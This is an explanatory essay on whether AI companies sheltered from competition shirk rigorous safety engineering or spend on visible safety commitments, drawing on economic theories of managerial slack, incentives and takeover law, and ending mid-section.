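# Whether AI safety work is an effortful duty that managers shirk or an amenity they indulge

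## The question: what managers do when nobody presses them

Economists have long asked what managers do with their time and their company's money once competitors and shareholders stop pressing them. Some think that managers avoid effort. If so, a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level) will neglect safety work when it has few rivals. Others think that managers spend on things they like, including good causes, in which case the same developer may do more for safety than one under pressure. The answer could also differ between signing a public pledge and running an insider-threat programme, a set of controls that keeps the company's own staff from stealing its models or leaking its secrets.

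### A pledge and a security programme

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Signing took the executives little more than a trip to Washington, but keeping the promises would take much more work, mostly out of public view.

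An insider-threat programme mainly protects a model's weights, the numerical values that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the think tank RAND, described them as an AI company's crown jewels and warned that a thief could abuse them almost without restraint. It added that if AI systems became much more capable within a few years, adequate security would require far more investment than companies seemed on course to make.

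The *Issue Brief* on security practices from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry association, lists what such a programme involves. Managers should give each employee only the access the job requires. Security-critical tasks should need two or more administrators acting together. Someone has to keep permissions and access records up to date, log what staff do on company systems, look for anomalies, label sensitive information and train employees to watch for trouble among their colleagues.

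Nearly every item on that list annoys somebody, and if all of them work, the result is only that no incident occurs. An engineer who could read everything now has to ask for access. A job that took one person a minute now waits for a colleague's approval. Logs are useless unless someone reads them, and whoever does will eventually have to question a valued employee.

In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an engineer at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the news did not surprise a number of former employees. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They said most of the company's code sat in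 a single repository, where anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights.

Suppose that no rival is close behind, shareholders ask few questions, and no lender or court poses a threat. What a manager does then depends on what the manager wants. Most people would guess that the manager makes the White House pledge, which takes almost no effort and earns praise, but neglects the insider-threat programme. A manager who worries a great deal about stolen weights might instead skip the pledge and keep the security team.

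### Market power, rent and slack

A firm has market power when it can keep its prices above cost without losing its customers to rivals. It doesn't have to be the only seller. In *Corporate Power in the Marketplace*, Means (1983) described the market power of a few large corporations that compete but still have some discretion over their prices. This is closer to the situation in AI, where a handful of companies lead, than a textbook monopoly is.

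Rent is profit beyond what a firm needs to stay in business, and it usually comes from market power. The investor Peter Thiel, in *All Happy Companies Are Different*, a chapter of *Zero to One* (2014), compared US airlines with Google in 2012. The airlines made 37 cents per passenger trip on an average fare of $178, while Google kept 21 per cent of its $50 billion in revenue. Part of Google's profit was an ordinary return on its investors' money, but if Google had a monopoly in search, as Thiel believes, much of the rest was rent. Wasting a dollar per passenger would have left an airline with a loss, whereas Google could have wasted billions and stayed comfortably profitable. Managerial slack is waste or low effort that a firm can survive because rivals and owners do not punish it.

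Owners matter here as much as rivals do. In a large company, shareholders own the business and salaried managers run it, a separation that Means and Adolf Berle made famous in a 1932 book. A shareholder with a tiny stake has little reason to check on the managers, but an investor who buys the whole company has a strong one. Alchian and Kessel (1962) pointed out in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money* that monopoly alone need not make managers lazy, because where investors can freely buy companies, control of a monopoly will pass to whoever can get the most profit out of it. Slack lasts only if something keeps owners, as well as rivals, from putting pressure on the managers.

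Pressure means how strongly competition, owners, lenders or courts make managers bear the consequences of lost profit. A sheltered manager is one under weak pressure, for example because of a captive market, scattered shareholders, a founder's controlling vote or a law that makes takeovers difficult.

### The quiet life and the manager's own causes

The quiet-life hypothesis holds that sheltered managers avoid effort, conflict and hard decisions. The British economist John Hicks named it in 1935, in a survey of the theory of monopoly. He argued from the fact that profit changes little near its maximum. For example, a monopolist with no costs who can sell *q* units at a price of 100 − *q* makes the most profit, 2,500, at 50 units. At 45 units profit is still 2,475, so a manager who misses the best output by a tenth loses one per cent of the profit. Finding the exact optimum takes trouble,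 and Hicks suspected that people in monopolistic positions find extra trouble especially irksome and would use their advantage to avoid it. He wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." Textbooks use the remark more broadly. Lumen Learning's *The Inefficiency of Monopoly* uses it to mean that monopolies may bank their profits and stop trying to please customers. Hicks's own argument applies only to small misses, so it does not cover one as large as the theft of a frontier model.

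The rival view starts from managerial discretion, the freedom of managers to pursue their own aims with the firm's money. Alchian and Kessel argued that people want many things besides wealth, among them esteem, friends and ease, and that they take more of whatever becomes cheaper. A monopolist that earns too much invites regulators or an antitrust suit, so its owners cannot take home every extra dollar. Spending some of the extra money inside the firm therefore costs them little. Alchian and Kessel expected such firms to have thicker rugs, more congenial staff and longer holidays, and to give more to education, science and charity. They wrote that private competitors value these things just as highly, but that the gifts "cost monopolists less". On this view, safety work can be an amenity, something managers value for its own sake and buy with the firm's money.

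An amenity need not be admirable. Alchian and Kessel chose religious discrimination in hiring as their evidence. In a sample of 352 Harvard Business School graduates, 36 per cent were Jewish, but the share was under 18 per cent among the 74 who worked in transport, utilities and finance, which Alchian and Kessel classed as relatively monopolised. Other differences between the industries could explain part of the gap. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that managers free of competitive pressure will spend money on good causes.

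The two views are closer than they look, since Alchian and Kessel count ease among the things people want. Both views hold that a sheltered manager gets more of what the manager likes, but they disagree about whether safety work is a pleasure or toil. In *The Efficiency Cost of Market Power in the Banking Industry*, a study of American banks, Berger and Hannan named both a quiet life and managers' taste for spending as reasons why costs might be high in concentrated markets. Total costs would look much the same in either case, so settling the dispute requires looking at what the money was spent on.

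### Telling two kinds of safety work apart

Rigorous safety engineering, such as securing model weights, monitoring, thorough testing and following up incidents, is laborious work that lowers risk and is hard to see from outside. Visible safety commitments are pledges, published frameworks, reports, institutes and memberships that outsiders can see and credit. Which category an activity belongs to depends on who bears the effort, who can see the result and who gets the credit.

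| Activity | Who bears the effort | Who can see the result | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a pledge | A few executives and lawyers | Anyone | The company and its leaders |
| Insider-threat programme | Security staff, and every engineer who loses access | Almost nobody outside | Hardly anyone, since a theft that never happens makes no news |
| Published safety research | Researchers | Anyone who can follow the paper | The researchers and the company |
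| Model report | The people who run the tests | Outsiders see the document and little of the testing | The company |

Many activities are part visible commitment and part engineering. Published safety research takes real work and may reduce risk at every company that reads it, yet it is as visible as a pledge. Managers' reasons for funding it mostly resemble their reasons for making visible commitments, but its effect on safety is mostly like that of engineering. A model report, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, is easier to divide, because the document is a visible commitment and the testing behind it is engineering. A company can cut the testing a long way before readers of the document notice.

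The Frontier Model Forum recommends independent audits partly because they let a company demonstrate that it follows good practice. A trustworthy audit lets outsiders give credit for safety work they otherwise couldn't see, so even a manager who cares only about reputation has a reason to do it.

### The claim that rents would pay for safety

The difference between the two kinds of work matters most for an argument in favour of having few AI developers. Thiel argues generally that a restaurant fighting for every customer can think only of money, while a monopolist has room to care about its workers, its products and the wider world. He also concedes that Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", was partly branding. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* makes the corresponding case for AI, that a single company with a clear lead and a concern for safety could move cautiously. In an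 interview for the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the political economist Wioletta Dziuda suggested both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, to give them room for safety as well as new capabilities.

A dominant developer may have room to spend more on safety and still not do it. If the quiet-life hypothesis describes AI managers, the developer will leave its access logs unread and spend the rents on comfort. If managers indulge causes that bring them esteem, it will found institutes and publish frameworks, but a spy on the staff will be able to steal the model weights about as easily as before. The argument for having few developers needs a more demanding assumption than either of these, that managers care enough about the outcome to pay for tedious work nobody will applaud. Some may, but safety would then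 depend on their character. AI Impacts acknowledges this problem when it notes that outsiders would have few ways to respond if a sole developer turned out to be careless.

Having fewer rivals would also remove some of the reasons competition gives companies to do safety work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the projects that aim at artificial general intelligence, lists three: competitors scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than the others, and build safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference. The last two depend on what outsiders can see, so they should encourage visible commitments more than weight security. They also make pledges harder to interpret, because a company under heavy pressure may sign one as advertising rather than as an indulgence.

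### Haste is a separate question

Competition may also make companies hurry. Delaying a release for more tests can lose a company market share, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They found that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Each company in the model acts in its own interest, but the model doesn't include managers who are lazy or want praise, so the result doesn't show what managers would do with the extra time if they had no rivals.

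The complaints at OpenAI suggest that haste weakened its security, but there are other possible causes, including slack. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". According to one of Reuters's sources, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August 2026. OpenAI already employed these engineers, but the move alone does not show why they had been doing other work.

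A third cause is a low private return to safety, meaning the profit a firm gains or loses from additional safety work, not counting harm to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because the businesses and their customers keep part of the benefit. A diligent manager who cared only about profit would make the same choice.

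These causes call for different remedies. Removing rivals should reduce haste, but it would give managers more room to slacken, and the company would bear no more of the harm it does to outsiders than before. Weak security at a company in the middle of a race is therefore a poor guide to what the same company would do after winning it.

### Kinds of evidence

Formal theories of managers can show which tastes lead to which kinds of safety spending, but not which tastes real managers have. Changes in law come closer to an experiment. When some US states made hostile takeovers harder, managers there became better protected than managers elsewhere, and Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used the difference to infer what goals managers pursue. Such studies are good at separating cause from coincidence, but they mostly measure wages, factories and profits, which are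 only distantly related to the security of model weights.

Accident and violation records from other industries measure safety directly, but firms with market power also differ from their competitors in size, age and equipment, and some firms report more honestly than others. Scorecards grade the AI companies themselves, though largely from what the companies publish, which tilts the grades toward visible commitments. Insider accounts, audits and incident reports reveal hidden work, but they depend on a few people, some of them aggrieved, and on auditors whose access the company controls. Models of an AI industry with fewer developers can show how haste and rents change together, but only if someone first supplies a believable account of how managers spend the rents.

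## Theory: shirked effort, indulged causes and safety that pays

Any forecast of what an AI developer would do with its rents depends on some theory of managers. Some economic theories concern managers' effort and others concern their tastes, while a simpler view is that managers do whatever is profitable. These theories conflict less than their reputations suggest, because some mostly deal with the effort a manager makes and others with the money a company spends.

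### Slack and its causes

Economists grew interested in lazy management partly because the estimated losses from monopoly were surprisingly small. A monopolist charges too much and sells too little, and in the 1950s Arnold Harberger estimated that ending this in the United States would raise national income by about a thirteenth of one per cent. The loss stays small even under more pessimistic assumptions. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, gives an example in which monopolists produce half of a country's output, charge 20 per cent more than competitors would and sell 30 per cent less as a result. The loss is roughly half of 20 per cent times 30 per cent, which is 3 per cent of the monopolists' output and 1.5 per cent of the country's. Leibenstein concluded that economists were measuring the wrong thing.

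Such estimates assume that every firm gets as much as it can from the people and machines it pays for. Leibenstein thought that few firms did, and called the shortfall X-inefficiency. Two oil refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart, and for years one had nearly double the labour productivity of the other. New managers then took over the worse refinery and greatly improved it with the same workforce. International Labour Organization missions to factories in Asia and Israel often cut unit costs by more than a quarter, mainly by rearranging the plant or the work. When mission members returned to some of the firms in India and Pakistan, they found managers had gone back to the old methods. Ignorance can't explain the relapse, because those managers already knew a better way.

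Leibenstein admitted that these firms might be unusual. Few of the examples compare a monopolist with a competitor, so they are better evidence that slack exists than that weak competition causes it. He explained the slack by arguing that output depends on motivation, because an employment contract cannot specify how hard someone will work and nobody knows exactly how much a given staff and plant could produce. Under light competition, he wrote, many people give up effort, search and "the control of other peoples' activities" in return for less pressure and better relations with colleagues.

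Rigorous safety engineering consists largely of the things Leibenstein's managers give up. Testing takes effort, finding flaws takes search, and an insider-threat programme requires controlling what colleagues can see and do, which puts some strain on office friendships.

The article drew fierce criticism, and Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, names the Chicago economist George Stigler as the leading critic. Stigler objected that a person who takes it easy wastes nothing and has chosen leisure over output. Alchian and Kessel had already written in 1962 that apparent inefficiency in a sheltered firm may be managers efficiently getting what they want. A security log gives no protection if nobody reads it, whether that neglect is called inefficiency or a choice of leisure.

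### Why more rivals can mean less effort

The idea that competition keeps managers from slacking proved hard to model. Hart (1983), in *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, modelled it by assuming that costs rise and fall together across an industry, and that owners run some of the firms while salaried managers run the rest. Suppose a manager has to deliver a profit of $10 a unit at a price of $50, and a cheaper input cuts unit costs from $40 to $35. A monopolist's manager can report the usual $10 and waste the other $5. If owner-run rivals enjoy the same saving, they expand and the price falls to, say, $46, which leaves the manager only $1 to waste.

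Hart, though, makes the unusual assumption that managers need a subsistence income and care about no money beyond it. Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, assumed a more ordinary desire for pay and found that competition could make slack worse. Scharfstein took the reversal as a sign that economists did not yet understand how competition affects incentives.

Klaus Schmidt's *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition* (1997) explains why competition can either raise or lower managers' effort. More competition makes a badly run firm more likely to close, and a manager who fears this works harder. But it also shrinks the firm's profits, so owners have less to gain from a hard-working manager and may stop paying for one. In one of Schmidt's examples, effort can rise as the first rivals enter a monopolist's market, but it eventually falls as competition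 intensifies. Cuñat and Guadalupe (2005) describe a similar tension, in which rivalry makes it more rewarding to win customers from other firms but may leave each firm with fewer customers overall. *Competition and Incentives*, by Schmidt, Fey and Thoma (2017), notes that cutting costs tends to become less profitable as competitors multiply, and uses two experiments to look for other ways in which competition motivates people.

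Monopoly may also leave owners with less information about their managers. Farrell, in *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor*, points out that the owners of a monopoly cannot set up a contest between top managers. With several frontier developers, a board can at least ask why a competitor's model resisted an attack that its own did not, but the board of a sole developer would have no one to compare its chief executive with. Boards can only compare what they can see, and one company's board has little idea how well another company guards its weights.

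If AI development has more competitors than the number at which managers' effort peaks in Schmidt's model, losing one or two would increase effort, while losing all of them might reduce it again. But these models describe effort that raises profit, so they apply to safety engineering only to the extent that it is profitable. That is a separate question from how many developers there are.

### Managers who buy what they like

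Theories of taste go back to Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), which treats prejudice as something an employer pays for. An employer who won't hire Black workers accepts a lower return, as another might for a pleasant office. Alchian and Kessel noticed a puzzle in Becker's figures, which showed more discrimination among monopolistic firms. Prejudice costs a monopolist money too, so by Alchian and Kessel's own argument about takeovers, someone less prejudiced should end up in control.

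They explained this by the limit on what a monopolist can safely earn. Once profits reach the limit, spending more inside the firm costs it little, but below the limit the effect disappears. They expected utilities to trim their comforts during inflation, when regulators are slow to approve higher prices and profits fall below the permitted level. By the same reasoning, a company that funds safety work as an amenity should cut it when money gets tight.

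Investors in OpenAI, including Microsoft, once agreed to cap their profits at up to one hundred times what they had put in, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. In Alchian and Kessel's theory, such a cap makes amenities cheap only when a company is close to reaching it, and few investments ever return a hundredfold. Alchian and Kessel thought their analysis applied almost unchanged to non-profit organisations, where nobody may take the surplus for themselves, so OpenAI's original non-profit fits their theory better than the company that grew out of it.

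Oliver Williamson's *Managerial Discretion and Business Behavior* (1963) was more specific about what managers like. Williamson's managers want a large staff, pay and perks beyond what it would take to keep them, and money to invest as they please, and they pursue all of these once shareholders have received an acceptable profit. A bigger staff brings status and often leads to a bigger salary. Taxes that would not change a pure profit maximiser's hiring therefore change theirs. A higher tax rate on profits makes staff relatively cheap, so they hire more people, while a fixed levy makes the firm poorer, so they hire fewer.

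A manager of this kind might well enjoy having a large safety department but take little interest in its work, so headcount is weak evidence of rigour. Procedures are weak evidence too. Alchian and Kessel expected sheltered firms to have costly administrative arrangements that reduce the strain on executives, and a safety review committee could be one of these if it mostly spares the chief executive from having to decide.

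Michael Jensen and William Meckling, in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), traced the problem to ownership. A founder who owns the whole company pays a full dollar for each dollar of perquisites, but one who has sold nine-tenths of the shares pays ten cents. Their examples of perquisites include charitable donations, the affection of employees and a bigger computer than the work requires. They thought monopoly made no difference, because the owners of a monopoly gain as much from stopping waste as any other owners. Farrell's point about contests partly answers this, because owners who want to stop waste still have to recognise it. Jensen and Meckling also suspected that the more serious conflict was over effort, with managers whose stakes had shrunk no longer looking for good new projects, so the paper contains a quiet-life theory as well as its better-known theory of perquisites.

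In all these accounts, managers support good causes because they enjoy doing so. Giovanni Cespa and Giacinta Cestone proposed a different motive in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Managerial Entrenchment* (2007). An underperforming chief executive who expects to lose the job makes concessions to social activists, which gives them a reason to resist a replacement. Managers may therefore become more generous when they are under more pressure. Cespa and Cestone recommended formal protections for stakeholders that outlast any particular chief executive, so that activists have no reason to defend a bad one. If the chief executive of an AI company signed a safety pledge during a boardroom fight, it would fit this account better than any theory of amenities.

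### Rewarding what can be measured

Managers who are neither lazy nor vain may still neglect safety engineering because of how owners reward them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers also encourage curiosity and help children to write and speak well, which standard tests miss, so a bonus for test scores affects how teachers divide their time as well as how hard they work.

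Their model has an employer who sees only imperfect signals of what a worker does and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus tied to those signals. In the version with two tasks, of which only one is measurable, the best bonus rate on the measurable task is proportional to

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂

*B*₁ is what a little more of the measurable task is worth to the employer, and *B*₂ is what a little more of the unmeasurable task is worth. *C*₁₂ is how much harder one task gets as the worker does more of the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasurable task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The employer should offer a smaller bonus, or even none, when the tasks compete for attention (*C*₁₂ is positive), and a larger one when doing one task makes the other easier (*C*₁₂ is negative).

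Holmstrom and Milgrom use home repairs as an example. A homeowner can check whether a builder finished on time but can't easily measure care and helpful advice. They assume that the job is worthless without some of that care, and that builders will willingly do a certain amount of work before it becomes a burden. On a flat fee, a builder will do that much and doesn't mind how to divide it, so the homeowner can simply ask for care. Any bonus for speed, however small, gives the builder a reason to put every hour into speed. The flat fee is therefore the best contract, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

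An AI company can easily measure release dates, benchmark scores and revenue, but it is nearly impossible to measure the thefts of model weights that its security prevents. A board that pays its executives for launches will therefore get less security, even if every member values it. Within the safety budget, outside praise for published frameworks can likewise shift managers' attention from access controls to frameworks. The exception is when the visible task requires the hidden one. For example, rewarding good model reports may increase testing if an auditor makes sure that nobody can write a report without doing the tests.

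Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that employers put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and offer strong bonuses only for the first. They also find that an employer should restrict outside activities most tightly where the main work is hard to measure. By this logic, an AI developer should pay its security staff plain salaries and give them no stake in release dates, though someone would still have to settle disputes between them and the staff on launch bonuses.

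Competition for staff can make it harder to keep those bonuses modest. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Bonus Culture*, consider employers who cannot tell which workers are the most able. Steep performance pay attracts the most able, who earn the most from it, so each employer offers more of it than would be best for the work. Workers then shift effort away from risk management, cooperation and long-term investment. Bénabou and Tirole quote Sandy Weill, a former chief executive of Citigroup, who told the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis that a bank that didn't match its rivals would lose its people.

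In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a single dominant employer makes the opposite mistake and sets bonuses too low, to keep more of what able workers produce. Total welfare is highest at an intermediate level of competition. This result assumes that workers differ in ability. If they differ in conscience instead, competition for them is either harmless or beneficial. Frontier developers compete for both able and conscientious researchers, so the theory doesn't settle which effect is larger in AI.

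### A small model of a manager with both tastes

The following model is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers that describe no real company. A manager chooses an amount *e* of rigorous safety engineering and an amount *v* of visible spending on safety, to make the following as large as possible:

*p*(*be* + *rv* − *v*²/2) + *av* + *me* − *e*²/2

The bracket contains the effect on the company's profit, and *p* is pressure, the share of that effect the manager feels. The private return to safety engineering, net of equipment costs and delays, is *b*. The return to visibility, such as sales and goodwill, is *r*. The manager's taste for visible causes is *a*, and the manager's concern for real safety is *m*.

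Visible spending costs money, so *v*²/2 is inside the bracket and a sheltered manager hardly feels it. Engineering takes effort from the manager, so *e*²/2 is outside the bracket and shelter does not reduce it.

An extra unit of engineering is worth *pb* + *m* to the manager and causes *e* in trouble, so the manager stops at *e* = *pb* + *m*, or does none if that sum is negative. An extra unit of visible spending brings *pr* + *a* and costs *pv*, so the manager stops at *v* = *r* + *a*/*p*. The table shows what happens when pressure drops from 1 to 0.25.

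| | Pressure 1 | Pressure 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering that pays, and a manager indifferent to real safety (*b* = 1, *m* = 0) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Engineering that loses money, and a manager who cares about real safety (*b* = −0.4, *m* = 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Visible spending in either case (*r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.2) | 0.7 | 1.3 |

After pressure drops, the indifferent manager does a quarter as much engineering as before and nearly twice as much visible spending, so both theories are right about this manager. The increase takes visible spending well past the point where it is profitable. Visible spending added 0.105 to profit under full pressure but reduces it by 0.195 under weak pressure.

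For the manager who cares, weaker pressure quadruples the engineering, because the owners punish its cost less severely. Shelter reduces engineering when it is profitable (*b* is positive). When it loses money (*b* is negative), shelter can increase it, but only if the manager cares enough to outweigh the remaining pressure. With *b* at −0.4 and pressure at 0.25, a manager whose *m* is below 0.1 still does no engineering. As pressure approaches zero, engineering approaches *m*, the amount the manager would choose out of personal concern alone.

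At a real company, *b* probably differs from task to task. Basic protection of model weights should pay for itself, because a thief could hand the company's main product to a rival. Defences against a determined foreign intelligence service, or tests for harms that would fall mostly on third parties, may well lose money. A sheltered manager with a moderate conscience could then neglect basic security and spend generously on research into remote dangers.

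The model is much simpler than a real company. In it, visible spending grows without limit as pressure falls towards zero, which no company's budget would allow. Engineering and visible work don't compete for the manager's attention, whereas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory they would. The returns *b* and *r* stay the same when pressure changes, although losing a competitor would probably alter them.

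### Safety as ordinary business

Managers may have no special feelings about safety. Safety can still be profitable, because hospitals and banks want models that behave predictably, many researchers prefer a responsible employer, scandals drive customers away, and courts can award damages. A developer that treats safety like any other business expense will do as much of it as is profitable. In the model, *a* and *m* are then zero and pressure stays at 1, so *e* = *b* and *v* = *r*.

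Strong pressure from investors and suppliers at the frontier makes this reading plausible. Training a leading model costs so much that a developer needs very large investors and suppliers of computing power. They won't put billions into a company that might shelve a finished model out of conscience if they can fund a competitor that would sell it. On this argument, a developer that indulges its conscience too far runs out of money or computers, so only profit maximisers stay at the frontier, whatever their founders believe.

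In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the outcome to "superstakeholders", its term for staff and suppliers with large stakes in future profits. OpenAI and Anthropic had both designed their boards to resist shareholders, but neither design gave much protection against superstakeholders.

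The chapter takes its title from a theory by Oliver Hart, who also wrote the 1983 model of slack, and Luigi Zingales. They imagine a bidder who offers shareholders a high price for a company and plans to make it dirtier and more profitable. Even shareholders who dislike the plan sell, because they know their few shares won't decide the outcome. The board anticipates this and makes the company dirtier itself, even if neither the directors nor the shareholders are greedy.

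The argument about the frontier relies on a race between developers, so it can't establish that the winner would keep maximising profit afterwards, which is the case that matters most here. Investors can discipline a developer as long as they have another one to fund, but they would lose much of their influence if a few companies came to dominate and could pay for new models out of their own profits. Staff may keep their influence because they can still resign, though a sole developer's staff would have fewer places to go.

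Profit-seeking managers would still respond to having fewer competitors, because the returns would change. Customers with no alternative would punish an incident less, which lowers *b*. But a company that people think of as the whole AI industry would bear more of the public anger and new regulation after a serious accident, which raises *b*. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Models of the AI race, discussed later, add the effect of haste.

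Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explains how competition can reduce ethical behavior even among people who value it. He assumes that proprietors value ethical conduct and, as with most goods, want more of it as they get richer. If one firm hires children because they are cheaper, it can lower its prices. Its competitors then earn less and become less willing to pay extra to avoid child labor. If competition is intense enough, firms that still refuse to hire children close.

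The mechanism only works for misconduct that cuts costs. Shleifer distinguishes between a bribe to avoid a tax and a bribe for a permit to which the firm was already entitled. Competition spreads the tax bribe because it lets a firm undercut its rivals, whereas the permit bribe raises the firm's costs and gives it a reason to complain. Skipping a slow safety test resembles the tax bribe. Shleifer's argument therefore applies to engineering that loses money (a negative *b*) and applies little to security that pays for itself.

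Alchian and Kessel's monopolist buys more amenities because they have become cheap, while Shleifer's proprietor buys more ethics because rents have made the proprietor richer. The illustrative model includes only the price effect, so a developer with large rents might do more safety work than the model implies if its managers care about real safety.

Shleifer also expects persuasion to work better on firms that earn rents, citing protests against Nike, whose brand earns it enough that it can afford to stop hiring children. But protesters can only press for changes they know about, so a campaign against a dominant AI developer would probably get it to publish a better policy well before it tightened access to its code.

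Shleifer ends hopefully, arguing that competition makes societies richer, and that richer societies pay more for ethical conduct and adopt better ideas of what it is. He scorns the simpler hope that markets eventually punish bad firms, since firms that behave well may not survive that long. His own argument also needs time, so while it suits abuses that a society can regret and then stop, it fits badly with an accident that nobody can undo.

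### Paying other people to do the tedious part

Chief executives hire people to read access logs, which costs the company money but takes the executives very little effort. This is a serious objection to theories of managerial shirking, because a sheltered manager can spend company money on diligence just as on thick carpets.

If a manager can simply buy engineering, its cost goes inside the model's bracket with the cost of visible spending, and the manager chooses *e* = *b* + *m*/*p*. The indifferent manager, with *b* at 1 and *m* at 0, buys one unit whatever the pressure. The manager who cares, with *b* at −0.4 and *m* at 0.5, goes from 0.1 to 1.6 units when pressure drops from 1 to 0.25. In this version shelter never reduces engineering, and even a little concern can increase it substantially.

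A company can't buy all of its safety work, however. When a security team reports that a release isn't safe, somebody senior has to delay the launch, disappoint customers and face the staff who worked through the weekend to finish it. Somebody also has to want to hear the report. Alchian and Kessel listed congenial colleagues "who never say anything annoying" among the comforts of sheltered managers, but testers who try to break the company's own models are there to report unwelcome findings.

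Leibenstein had evidence that firms benefit from hired diligence only if their managers are willing to accept it. A study of British management consultants, covering 600 jobs with measurable results, found that clients earned an average return of about 200 per cent on the fees, yet relatively few firms hired consultants. Its author, J. Johnston, observed that unwilling managers are unlikely to hire a consultant or keep one for long. The International Labour Organization's missions traced some low productivity to top managers who cared about commerce and finance and treated running the factory as a minor matter. Some AI executives may see security the same way.

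Most engineering probably needs both the company's money and the manager's attention. If each unit uses some of each, so that the model has *e*²/2 inside the bracket and again outside it, the best choice becomes *e* = (*pb* + *m*)/(1 + *p*). When pressure drops, the indifferent manager's *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and that of the manager who cares rises from 0.05 to 0.32. Shelter now increases engineering if the manager's concern *m* is greater than the private return *b*, and reduces it if *m* is smaller.

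The mixture will vary by task. A company can hire people to do most of the work of encrypting weights and logging access. Stopping a launch or acting on what the logs reveal about a star researcher takes mostly nerve, and the quiet-life hypothesis should best explain how managers behave in those cases. Tests of these theories, covered in the next section, mostly measure things managers can buy or build, such as wages and factories.

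The table below gives the predictions for a developer whose managers come under weaker pressure while the returns *b* and *r* stay the same.

| Reading | Rigorous safety engineering | Visible safety commitments | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers want a quiet life | Falls, especially where it means delay or conflict | Easy pledges continue, and those that cause arguments lapse | Sheltered managers who delay launches on their own initiative |
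| Managers enjoy esteem | Falls or stays the same, since few outsiders notice it | Rises | Visible spending that stays flat as pressure weakens |
| Managers care about real safety | Rises if concern exceeds the private return | Rises only where managers think it reduces risk | Sheltered managers who leave known security gaps open |
| Managers court allies to keep their jobs (Cespa and Cestone) | No clear change | Falls once the job is secure | Pledges that multiply after the threat to the manager has passed |
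| Safety is ordinary business | Stays at the level that pays | Stays at the level that pays | Large changes in either when only the pressure has changed |

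## Changes in law and tax: what managers did when pressure rose or fell

Companies sheltered from pressure usually differ from exposed ones in other ways too. For example, managers who expect bad results have a reason to build takeover defences, so the defences may not have caused the weak performance at well-defended companies. Economists therefore look for cases where a legislature changed the pressure on some managers but not others, for reasons unrelated to the managers' performance.

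### How a law can serve as an experiment

In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes, often to replace them. Raiders in the 1980s typically borrowed the money and repaid it by selling parts of the company. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 US states obstructed this strategy with business combination laws. For three to five years after a raider bought a large stake, these laws barred the company from merging with the raider or selling it assets, unless the board had agreed beforehand. Managers have great influence over boards, so the laws came close to giving them a veto. Alchian and Kessel had counted on takeovers to remove lazy managers from monopolies, and the laws weakened that threat.

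The law that protects a company depends on where it is incorporated, not where its factories are. Bertrand and Mullainathan give the example of two factories in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the Delaware company's managers gained protection, though both factories faced the same local economy.

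Suppose that hourly pay rises from $10.00 to $10.60 in the Delaware company's factory and from $10.00 to $10.40 in the other. The shared 40 cents reflects local conditions, and the extra 20 cents is the estimated effect of the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that pay in the two factories would have risen equally without the law, which nobody can observe. The states acted in different years, so a recession or boom in any one year is unlikely to explain the whole result.

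The method also requires that companies did not obtain the protection themselves, and some did. Executives of the bus company Greyhound, for example, practically wrote Arizona's law. But Bertrand and Mullainathan argue that usually a single threatened company did the lobbying, and that the other companies incorporated in the state did not bring about the law.

### Protected managers closed fewer plants and opened fewer

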